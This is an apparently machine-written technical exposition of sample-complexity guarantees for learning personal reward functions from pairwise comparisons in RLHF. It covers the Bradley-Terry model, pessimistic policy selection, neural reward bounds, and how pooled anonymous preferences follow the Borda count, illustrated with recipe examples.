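# Guarantees for learning personal reward functions from pairwise comparisons

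## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and what a guarantee must cover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. A pre-trained model can continue a text, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer that engineers could train it on. People can, however, pick the better of two answers. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to score responses, then trains the model to produce responses that score well.

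*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on example responses that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and the engineers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase the reward model's score for its responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The survey includes a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset, in which two systems were asked who is president of South Africa. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. A record like this contains a prompt, two responses and a choice, but no number for how much better the chosen response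 was.

The theory assumes that the person's choices depend on a reward function, which scores each response by how much the person would value it. Nobody observes this function, so the reward model is an estimate of it.

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices, which does little harm when one answer is wrong. But people can reasonably want different answers to the same question. For a risotto recipe, an experienced cook might want four lines with the ratio of stock to rice, while a beginner might want numbered steps and a warning about the heat, so no single answer suits both. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines personalised alignment as tailoring a language model to individual users' preferences.

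A calculation from *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) shows how much a system can gain by knowing who is asking. Suppose two cooks favour different recipes, and each picks their favourite 90% of the time. A system that must give both the same recipe matches a user's pick half the time on average, whereas one that knows which cook is asking matches it 90% of the time. Choosing for each user never does worse, but it does better only when people disagree about which response is better. If both cooks favoured the short recipe, one picking it 90% of the time and the other 60%, a single recipe would serve them as well as two.

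That calculation assumes the users' preferences are known. In practice a system has to learn them, perhaps from a few dozen choices per person, and a guarantee is a theorem about this learning. It typically states that, under certain assumptions, some error is below some bound with at least some probability after n comparisons. The number of comparisons that suffices for a given accuracy and probability is called the sample complexity. The assumptions, error measure, bound and probability can all differ between papers, so two papers' guarantees may have little in common.

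### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of the theory starts from one assumption about how a user chooses. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards that a user attaches to two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, puts the probability of choosing A over B at

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the user picks either with probability 0.5. If the rewards differ by 1, the user picks the better response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If they differ by 3, the probability is about 0.95. Under this model, users make more mistakes when the responses are close in reward.

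The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 0.73. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contains the general proposition, in which the constant may differ between prompts. A fitted reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore not evidence that the user liked the first response more. The ambiguity doesn't affect which response is best for a given prompt, because the constant shifts every candidate's reward equally.

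The scale of the rewards is harder to dismiss. Some users choose more carefully than others, so a common extension of the model divides the reward difference by a temperature τ, with a higher τ meaning noisier choices. But doubling both τ and every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a user with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which a labeller's accuracy on a pair falls from 90% to 75% when the temperature doubles, the same drop as if the difference in quality between the two options were halved.

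Theorists settle this by convention. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set the temperature to 1 and cap the size of the reward parameters. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, require a user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, then estimate the temperature from the choices. Their convention rules out a user who wants less of something that counts as good in the reward.

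The scale of the rewards does not affect which response ranks first, but it does affect standard RLHF. Standard RLHF maximises reward minus λ times the drift penalty, so doubling all rewards has the same effect on the best policy (the rule by which the model picks its responses) as halving λ. With λ fixed, a user whose choices look decisive would get a model that moves further from its starting point, whether the user feels strongly or just chooses consistently.

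### Fitting by maximum likelihood

For any candidate reward function, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice that the user actually made. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the function that makes the product of those probabilities largest, or equivalently maximises the sum of

log σ(r(chosen response) − r(rejected response))

over all comparisons. If a user compares A with B ten times and picks A seven times, the best-fitting difference is the one that gives A a probability of 0.7, which is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the user picks A all ten times, no finite difference is best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. A cap on the parameters prevents this. So does a prior distribution over them, which is what Shen and colleagues use.

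Nobody compares every pair of responses, so the reward model has to generalise. Much of the theory describes each prompt and response with a feature vector φ and models the reward as a weighted sum θ·φ. The features are the same for all users, while the weight vector θ records how much one user values each feature. Fitting then becomes logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues explain, which a computer can solve reliably. The features usually come from inside a language model, and even LLaMA 7B, a fairly small one, yields 4,096 numbers per response. No user will answer thousands of questions, which is the main reason for learning something from other users first.

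Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, this procedure finds the function in the fitted family whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. It weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so pairs that never occur have no weight. If the family contains a function that reproduces the user's true choice probabilities, an assumption known as realisability, the fit recovers those probabilities on the pairs that people compared.

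### Four targets, and why they come apart

Theorems in this field bound four kinds of error. The first is error in predicted choices. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. A finer measure compares the predicted choice probabilities with the true ones. The second is error in reward parameters, which is the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, bounded this kind of error for a fixed list of items, and their bounds depend on which pairs people compare.

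Suboptimality is the true reward a user loses, on average across prompts, by receiving the response the fitted model ranks highest instead of the best one available. Regret adds up such losses over the rounds in which a system learns while people use it. The system shows two responses per round, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) defines two ways to count their losses. Average regret is the mean of the two losses, and weak regret counts only the loss from the better response. If the best response is worth 1 and the system shows responses worth 0.8 and 0.2, the average regret for that round is 0.5 and the weak regret is 0.2. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) offers a guarantee stated as regret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the term differently, with "policy regret" meaning a gap in final performance, which is closer to suboptimality.

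A reward model can predict choices perfectly and still lead to bad picks. In the beginner's case, suppose each recipe has two features, detail and jokes. The beginner's true weights are 1 for detail and −2 for jokes. Every comparison so far has been between A and B, and the fitted weights are 1 for detail and +2 for jokes.

| Response | Detail | Jokes | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
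| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The fitted model predicts 0.73 for A against B, which is exactly right, so more comparisons of A with B would never reveal that it wrongly ranks C first. A system that follows the model serves C, and the beginner gets 2 units less reward than A would have given.

This example is extreme because the data contain nothing about the beginner's view of jokes, but thin data can do similar damage. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which following the maximum likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the user makes. Their bound on the parameter error still holds in this case. It weights the error in each direction by how much the compared responses vary in that direction, so a large error in a rarely compared direction adds little to the measured error.

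An error bound does limit the user's loss from the choice of response when it covers every candidate. Suppose that each fitted reward for a prompt is within ε of the true one, after allowing for the constant. The fitted model then underrates the best response by at most ε and overrates the one it picks by at most ε, so the user loses at most 2ε. If the reward gap, the difference in true reward between the best response and the next best, exceeds 2ε, the system picks the best response.

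A reward model can also lead to good choices without predicting preferences accurately. Multiplying correct weights by ten makes the predicted probabilities far too confident but doesn't change the ranking. Sun and Shen (2024) build on this point in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. For their purposes, a reward model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards.

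### Six questions for any guarantee

1. What does the result assume about how people choose? The Bradley-Terry model forces a kind of consistency. If the log-odds of A over B are 1, and those of B over C are also 1, then those of A over C must be 2. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how uneven attention across pairs generally breaks this rule, after which no reward function reproduces the choices. A steadier bias is harder to catch. A habitual liking for short answers or familiar formats can fit the model perfectly, and the fitted reward absorbs it as though it were considered judgement. More data will not repair a wrong assumption. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the average error in predicted probabilities after 131,072 comparisons was 0.028 when the choices followed the model and 0.066 when they did not.

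2. Could the data identify the target? Identifiability means that unlimited data of the given kind would determine the quantity sought. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even then, and they analyse how much this matters for different uses. The added constant does not matter for choosing a response, whereas the weight on jokes plainly does. With limited data the same problem appears as a simple count. Shen and colleagues use 29 reward dimensions for summaries of radiology reports, and because the weights sum to 1 they can vary in 28 independent directions. Twenty-five comparisons inform at most 25 of these directly, and the prior has to supply the rest. Pooling brings a separate difficulty, since choices from many users without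 their identities can hide how far those users disagree.

3. How fast does the estimate improve? For one user with known features the error shrinks roughly as the square root of the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. The multiplier in front depends on coverage, the extent to which the compared responses vary in the directions that matter for choosing the best one. Pukdee and colleagues have a related quantity, connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs pin down differences among the test responses. Their bound on accuracy starts from the share of test pairs with a true reward difference above some threshold, and subtracts a penalty that grows as connectivity falls. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following set. Training on HH-RLHF gave 74.0% accuracy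 and training on SHP gave 78.4%, although the HH-RLHF model had the larger reward differences; SHP had more than four times the connectivity. Four datasets are few, and another reward model supplied the test labels, so this is suggestive at most.

4. Does a good estimate lead to good responses? Shen and colleagues build a personal model by blending specialised models in proportion to the user's estimated weights. Even exact weights give the best blend only under a further assumption, which they state separately: that the best proportions are the weights themselves. Their experiments with simulated users give a reason for caution. Their estimator minimises the expected squared error in the weights under their model, and it varies less from sample to sample than maximum likelihood does, yet the blends from maximum likelihood often produced the outputs that the simulated users preferred. Evidence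 on accuracy is also mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reports that accuracy alone can be an inadequate predictor of final performance. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores strongly predicted the results of best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. For RLHF training it also mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same lineage.

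5. Does the algorithm that engineers run compute the estimate that the theorem covers? Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed, whereas the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF system from OpenAI, could train them further along with the reward. Zhu and colleagues also note that their better-performing algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network. Policy training brings its own trouble. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model is likely to produce. An end-to-end guarantee is one that runs from the comparisons collected, through the algorithm actually used, to the quality of the responses a user receives.

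6. Does the result hold for a new user? Many methods learn shared features from one group and then estimate a weight vector for each newcomer from a handful of choices. A theorem about the original group need not extend to that newcomer. It may require user diversity, the condition that the users' weight vectors together span the feature directions that have to be learned. If every earlier cook wanted more or less detail and none had a view about jokes, their choices could not teach the system that jokes matter, and a newcomer who hates them would gain nothing from a thousand more cooks of the same kind.

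## One user with known features: the theorem of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

The simplest version of the problem has one user and a set of comparisons collected before learning begins. Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this case in 2023, and Park and colleagues later extended the approach to many users who share features.

The reward of a response is again θ*·φ, where θ* is the user's true weight vector and the system knows all d features in φ exactly. The user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Every feature vector has length at most L, and θ* has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

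The entries of θ* must also sum to zero. If each response has its own indicator feature, this only fixes the arbitrary constant in the rewards. For other features it is a real restriction, but we can avoid it by adding a feature that equals 0 for every response, because the weight on that feature can take whatever value makes the sum zero without changing any reward.

### A bound on the estimation error

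Let xᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in the i-th comparison. Lemma 3.1 of the paper states that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

where the length on the left is measured with the matrix Σ + λI, so that ‖v‖² = vᵀ(Σ + λI)v.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ̂ | The maximum likelihood estimate of the user's weights |
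| n, d | The number of comparisons and the number of features |
| δ | The probability with which the bound may fail |
| Σ | The average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the comparisons, a matrix that records how much they vary in each direction |
| λ, I | A small positive number that the analyst picks, and the identity matrix |
| γ | 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which depends on the range of the rewards |
| C | A constant that is the same for every problem, with no stated value |

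When λ = 0, the square of the left-hand side is the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)² over the comparisons, so it measures the typical error in the fitted reward differences for pairs the user compared. λ can be 0 when the comparisons vary in every direction. Otherwise the bound includes the term λB², because the choices contain no information about some directions and only the cap B limits the error there.

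Suppose there are 10 features, LB is 1 and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 comparisons the bound is 0.58 times C, and with 50 it is 2.6 times C. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, no error in a reward difference can exceed 4. So even if C were only 1, the guarantee from 50 comparisons would rule out very little.

The proof compares the curvature of a loss function with its slope. Maximum likelihood minimises this loss, which is minus the average log-probability of the user's choices. If a step v away from the true weights has v·xᵢ = 0 for every pair, no predicted probability changes, so the loss does not change either. That is why the beginner's comparisons of recipes A and B fitted any weight on jokes equally well. In other directions the loss curves upwards. Its curvature along v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·xᵢ)², where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the two choices. If p(1 − p) never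 falls below γ, the curvature is at least γ·vᵀΣv.

The slope of the loss at the true weights would be zero if the user's choices matched their probabilities exactly. Because the choices are random, each comparison adds a random error with mean zero, multiplied by xᵢ, to the slope. These errors mostly cancel, leaving a slope of about √(d/n). If the loss has curvature γ, a slope of that size can shift its lowest point by only about √(d/n)/γ, which is the first term of the bound.

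### Why a wide range of rewards hurts

The quantity γ is p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by LB. The bound depends on γ²n, so the required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ², which grows with the range of the rewards.

| LB | Probability of the better response at a difference of LB | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 22,600 |

Raising LB from 1 to 5 therefore means that about 870 times as many comparisons are needed to keep the bound at the same value.

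Near-certain choices carry little information about the size of a reward difference. Suppose a user compares the same pair 100 times. If the true difference rises from 0 to 1, the expected number of times they pick the worse response falls from 50 to 27, which is easy to notice. If it rises from 5 to 6, the expected number falls from 0.67 to 0.25, and most such users would never pick the worse response in either case.

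For a single pair this hardly matters, because the system can identify which response wins. It matters when a response is better on one feature and worse on another. A cook who always picks the shorter recipe has shown that they value brevity, but not whether brevity outweighs a missing warning about the heat.

The stated value of γ is wrong and makes the bound look better than it is. Two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, which is the value used in the lemma's proof. With 2LB, the factor 1/γ² is about 91 at LB = 1 and about 485 million at LB = 5. The smaller numbers from the stated γ hold only if LB limits the reward differences themselves.

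The bound probably doesn't need the square in 1/γ². The proof allows for the maximum noise in every choice, although near-certain choices hardly vary. The standard large-sample calculation accounts for this and gives 1/γ instead. That still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards if the user's choices are mostly near-certain, but a user who faces many close choices will do much better than the worst case.

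### From estimates to choices: pessimism

An accurate fit on the compared pairs can still lead to a bad choice, as in the recipe with jokes. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means judging each option by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and compute Σ.
2. Form the set of all weight vectors whose distance from θ̂ is at most the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1. This set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
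3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set gives it, measured relative to a fixed reference feature vector ν.
4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Step 3 has a simple formula if we ignore the cap on the weights. The pessimistic score is the fitted reward minus a penalty, and the penalty is the radius of the set multiplied by

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄ − ν)‖,

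where φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. This number is large when φ̄ − ν points in a direction in which the comparisons rarely vary.

The scores below come from applying the algorithm to the beginner's three recipes, with recipe B as the reference, λ = 0.01 and a radius of 0.5. This radius is large enough for the set to contain the true weights.

| Recipe | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score | True reward |
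|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 5.02 | −2.02 | −1 |

Recipe C has the highest fitted reward, but that reward depends on a weight for jokes that no comparison has tested. The penalty cancels that reward, so the beginner gets recipe A.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy by the estimation bound multiplied by

‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) E[φ(s, π*(s)) − ν]‖,

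up to a constant. Here s is a random prompt and π*(s) is the best response to it. This second factor is the coverage coefficient. It measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best responses, and a smaller value means better coverage.

If the set contains the true weights, no policy's pessimistic score can exceed its true value. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic score, so that policy's true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic score. The user's loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its pessimistic score. Errors about other policies do not affect this bound, whereas a greedy system, which takes the response with the highest fitted reward, can go wrong through any response that it overrates.

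Nobody can compute the coverage coefficient in advance, since it depends on the unknown best responses. But the theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one. The algorithm will do nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well, even if they cover the best policy badly.

The reference vector ν keeps features that can't affect the choice from inflating the coverage coefficient. Suppose the only two responses to a prompt have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The weight on the first feature doesn't affect the choice, because both responses have the same value for it. But comparing them also gives no information about that weight, so without a reference the coefficient can be arbitrarily large. With (1, 0) as the reference, it is at most 1. The paper's rule of thumb is to use the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

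### A dataset on which greedy choice keeps failing

Theorem 3.9 shows that the penalty can be necessary. The example behind it has four responses to one prompt, with true weights of −1 and 0.1 on two features. (A third feature equals 0 throughout and makes the weights sum to zero.)

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
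| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The user compares responses 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 in the other. Only the comparison of responses 2 and 3 contains information about the first feature. The user prefers response 3, but with probability 0.27 they pick response 2 by chance. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is typically positive, and a greedy system serves response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, losing at least 1 in reward. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not correct the mistake.

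The proof multiplies 0.26, the chance of the unlucky choice rounded down, by 0.5, the chance that the other comparisons turn out roughly as expected, and by the loss of 1. The result is 0.13, which gives the claim that the expected loss is at least 0.1 at every sample size. The theorem covers every n above 1, but the step that gives the 0.5 assumes more than 500 comparisons. For smaller samples, Zhu and colleagues used a simulation, varying n from 10 to 500 and repeating each size 100 times. The estimation error shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy remained poor.

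The pessimistic algorithm avoids this failure. Only one of the n comparisons covers the first feature, so the penalty on responses 1 and 2 does not fade as n grows, while the penalty on response 4 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The algorithm chooses response 3, a loss of only 0.1 in reward for the user, until the penalty on response 4 drops below about 0.1, and then it switches to response 4. With the theorem's radius and C = 1, the switch takes roughly 200,000 comparisons, so in practice one would probably want a smaller radius.

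Maximum likelihood fails in this example because the share of informative comparisons falls towards zero as n grows, so the example does not show that the method is generally unsafe. If the user compared responses 2 and 3 in even 5% of cases, the fitted weights would approach the true ones and the greedy choice would eventually be right.

### A matching lower bound

Pessimism is also close to the best that any algorithm can do in the worst case. Theorem 3.10 shows that every algorithm has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ, provided that d exceeds 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough relative to dΛ². The upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way. Doubling the coverage coefficient therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

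The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, one response rarely appears in the comparisons, and its true reward is slightly above or slightly below that of another response that appears often. When Λ is 10, the rare response appears in 2% of the comparisons for its prompt. An algorithm has to determine which of the two is better separately for each prompt, and with too few comparisons it will often guess wrong.

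All of these problems have B = 1, so the lower bound does not show that the heavy dependence on the range of the rewards is unavoidable.

### When the features are trained too

For a language model, φ usually comes from the network with its last layer removed. The theorem applies if engineers freeze everything else and fit only the final weights. If they train the whole network on the comparisons, the argument fails. The differences xᵢ change during training, so no fixed matrix Σ describes what the data cover. The loss may have many local minima, and training may stop at weights that are not the maximum likelihood estimate. The set in step 2 of the pessimistic algorithm is also no longer guaranteed to contain the true weights. Zhu and colleagues list a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open problem.

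Freezing the features makes the theorem apply again, but everything the user cares about must then be a weighted sum of features that the network learned for other purposes. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so 50 comparisons from one user leave at least 4,046 independent directions with no data.

The theorem also assumes a system that finds the exact policy with the highest pessimistic score. Standard RLHF does not do this, but Zhu and colleagues see its drift penalty as a rough form of pessimism because it keeps the model close to responses that the data cover. This is plausible when the compared responses came from a similar model. In personalisation, the penalty is a weaker substitute for pessimism because it ignores which comparisons a particular user has made. For example, the penalty on a joke would be the same whether or not the user had answered questions about jokes.

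### Neural reward models

An appendix to the 2023 paper extends the estimation bound to nonlinear rewards. It replaces the feature vector with the gradient of the reward, which measures how much the reward changes when each parameter changes slightly. The new bound has an extra term that depends on how sharply the gradient can change, and this term does not shrink as n grows. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, B is 1, gradients have length at most 1, and the limit on their rate of change is 0.01. The bound then never falls below 0.32 times C, however many comparisons the user makes.

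*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed this floor. The earlier proof used a worst-case limit for a sum of random terms. The new proof shows that these terms, which have mean zero, largely average out as comparisons accumulate. The estimation error then goes to zero even for nonlinear rewards, with no direct limit on the complexity of the family. The true reward must still belong to the family, and its first and second derivatives must be bounded and smooth.

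The result also requires two conditions that restrict it much further. One is that the comparisons vary in every direction of the parameter space, which is impossible with fewer comparisons than parameters, so a user's 50 comparisons could support at most 50 trained parameters. Some networks fail this condition with any amount of data. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every reward unchanged, so no comparison can distinguish the two networks.

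The theorem also requires B, the cap on the length of the parameter vector, to be small. The limit on B tightens as the number of parameters grows and as the reward becomes more curved. With 84 parameters (the number in the paper's experiment), gradients of length at most 1, and a value of 0.01 for each of the three constants that limit curvature, B must be below 0.0025 even with the best possible comparisons, so the theorem in effect covers only rewards that are very nearly linear in their parameters.

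Chen and colleagues also claim an improvement for linear rewards, but it is smaller than it looks because their comparison holds λ fixed. With λ fixed, the older bound has a term that never vanishes, but Zhu and colleagues had already allowed λ to shrink as n grows, or to be zero when the comparisons vary in every direction.

The experiment is more encouraging because it tests a way to learn more from a few questions. Both papers suggest asking about pairs in directions that earlier comparisons cover poorly. Chen and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A reward model trained on 100 comparisons predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to strengthen the weakest direction raised it to 96.4%. The preferences came from the simulator's own reward function, so the test leaves out the difficulties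 of modelling human choices.

Another approach bounds the loss directly, without trying to recover the parameters. Chen and colleagues describe a pessimistic method of this kind by Zhan and colleagues (2023). Its coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the family, of the error on the best policy's responses to the typical error on the compared pairs. The method still works when different parameter settings give identical rewards, because only the rewards matter. However, the bound grows with the complexity of the family. Chen and colleagues correctly object that nobody can compute the coefficient without knowing the true reward, but the coverage coefficient for linear rewards has the same drawback.

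All these results assume that the true reward belongs to the fitted family. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and requires only that the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs. It uses a ReLU network that grows with the number of comparisons, so that the network approximates the reward more and more closely. The theorem bounds suboptimality, which the paper calls regret.

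It also includes a condition on how clear the user's preferences are. For any t between 0 and 1/2, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with probability at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α means clearer preferences. If the constant is 1 and α = 0.5, the best response may win 60% of the time or less on up to 10% of prompts. At α = 0.75, the limit is 0.1% of prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this amounts to a condition on the reward gap, which Kang (2026) also uses to obtain faster rates.

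When preferences are clear, a system can misjudge the rewards somewhat and still pick the right response. Let E be the mean squared error of the fitted rewards, summed over the possible responses. Luo and colleagues show that the loss is at most a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). The exponent is 1/3 without the condition and approaches 1 as α does. However, a greedy choice loses at most twice the largest reward error, as noted earlier, so the average loss over prompts is at most 2√E even without the condition. Their bound has a better exponent than this only when α is above 0.5.

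The full bound shrinks roughly as n^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))), where d is now the number of inputs to the reward function and β measures its smoothness. With 10 inputs, β = 2 and α = 0.75, halving the bound requires about 1,450 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a linear reward. With 4,096 inputs and the same β and α, the factor would be 2^3075. The theorem shows that a neural reward model can learn a reward of unknown form, but the rate is far too slow to explain why such models work with realistic amounts of data.

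The coverage condition is stricter than the one for pessimism. Luo and colleagues assume a fixed, finite list of responses, and the comparisons must link all of them often enough, including the bad ones. A language model writes new responses to every prompt, so its data do not have this form. The theorem also assumes that training finds the maximum likelihood estimate. The bound on E still depends on the range of the rewards, through a factor like 1/γ under the Bradley-Terry model. A large reward gap makes the best response easier to identify but the sizes of the rewards harder to estimate.

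In one of their simulations, Luo and colleagues used two possible responses, 10 inputs and 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the true choice probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10% to 80% of the training and validation comparisons. As the share of altered comparisons rose, the loss increased and varied more from run to run. They interpreted this as support for collecting clear preferences and perhaps filtering out ambiguous ones. But the altered choices no longer followed from the true reward, so the simulation shows the damage done by unreliable labels. This differs from the case of a user who is torn between two good responses, where picking the wrong one would do the user very little harm.

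## Many users pooled without identities: what binary choices cannot reveal

The results for one user assume that a single reward function produced every choice. Standard RLHF breaks this assumption because engineers fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, and the model's input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the user's identity and the instructions an annotator was following.

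### A pooled reward is not an average reward

Suppose that 70% of users prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of reward, while the other 30% prefer B by 4 units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, users in the majority pick A with probability 0.731 and users in the minority with probability 0.018. A random user therefore picks A with probability

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.517.

A pooled reward model fits this rate with a reward difference of ln(0.517/0.483), or about +0.07, so it ranks A first. But the average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. Compared with giving everybody B, giving everybody A lowers the average reward by 0.5, while giving each group its favourite raises it by 0.7.

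The two rankings disagree because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If the minority preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the average difference would fall to −11.3, but the choice rate for A would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512.

A better algorithm would not help, because a population in which everybody prefers A by the same 0.07 units would produce exactly the same anonymous choices. A has the higher average reward in that population, but B does in the divided one, so any algorithm must be wrong about one of the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that every deterministic algorithm misranks the average rewards of some population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the analysis to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language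 model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined chatbot for college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students lose advice they need on how to afford college.

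Average reward adds up rewards from different people, but choices do not fix the scale of each person's rewards, so the average depends on the convention used to set those scales. Personalisation avoids this problem because it only has to find the response that each user prefers.

### The Borda count

With more than two responses, we can say exactly how pooling ranks them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it follows the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. For a list of N responses, the Borda count of response a is

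BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ p(a, b), summed over every response b in the list,

where p(a, b) is the probability that a random user picks a over b, and p(a, a) = 1/2. It is the chance that a response beats a random member of the list.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. At the maximum likelihood fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals its win rate in the data. A higher fitted reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted rewards and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. If some pairs occur more often than others, the fit matches weighted win rates instead, and the order can change.

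In the example below, users always pick the response with the higher reward.

| Response | Reward to 60% of users | Reward to 40% of users | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

Pooling ranks B first, even though A has the highest average reward and 60% of users prefer it to B. B benefits because everybody prefers it to C. C is nobody's favourite, yet removing it from the list would put A first. A pooled reward model's ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses were in the comparisons.

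The example also shows how annotators could gain by lying, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.43 and their favourite would win.

The Borda count also equals the average, over users, of a response's percentile in each user's own ranking, which explains why strong preferences count for little. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 gave every user a reward equal to its number. A response at 0.8 or above gave half the users twice its number and the rest nothing. Response 0.9 has an average reward of 0.9 and a Borda count of 0.50. Response 0.79 has a lower average reward but a Borda count of 0.89, since nobody dislikes it. The rewards learned from the pooled comparisons closely followed the Borda count.

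Pooling ranks responses by average reward if each user's deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and the differences between deviations can be arbitrarily close to zero. Random errors of judgement might meet this condition, but tastes usually don't. A cook who hates jokes gives a lower reward to every recipe that contains one, so the deviations for those recipes are correlated. The condition isn't necessary for a correct ranking, but it tends to fail in just the cases where personalisation would be useful.

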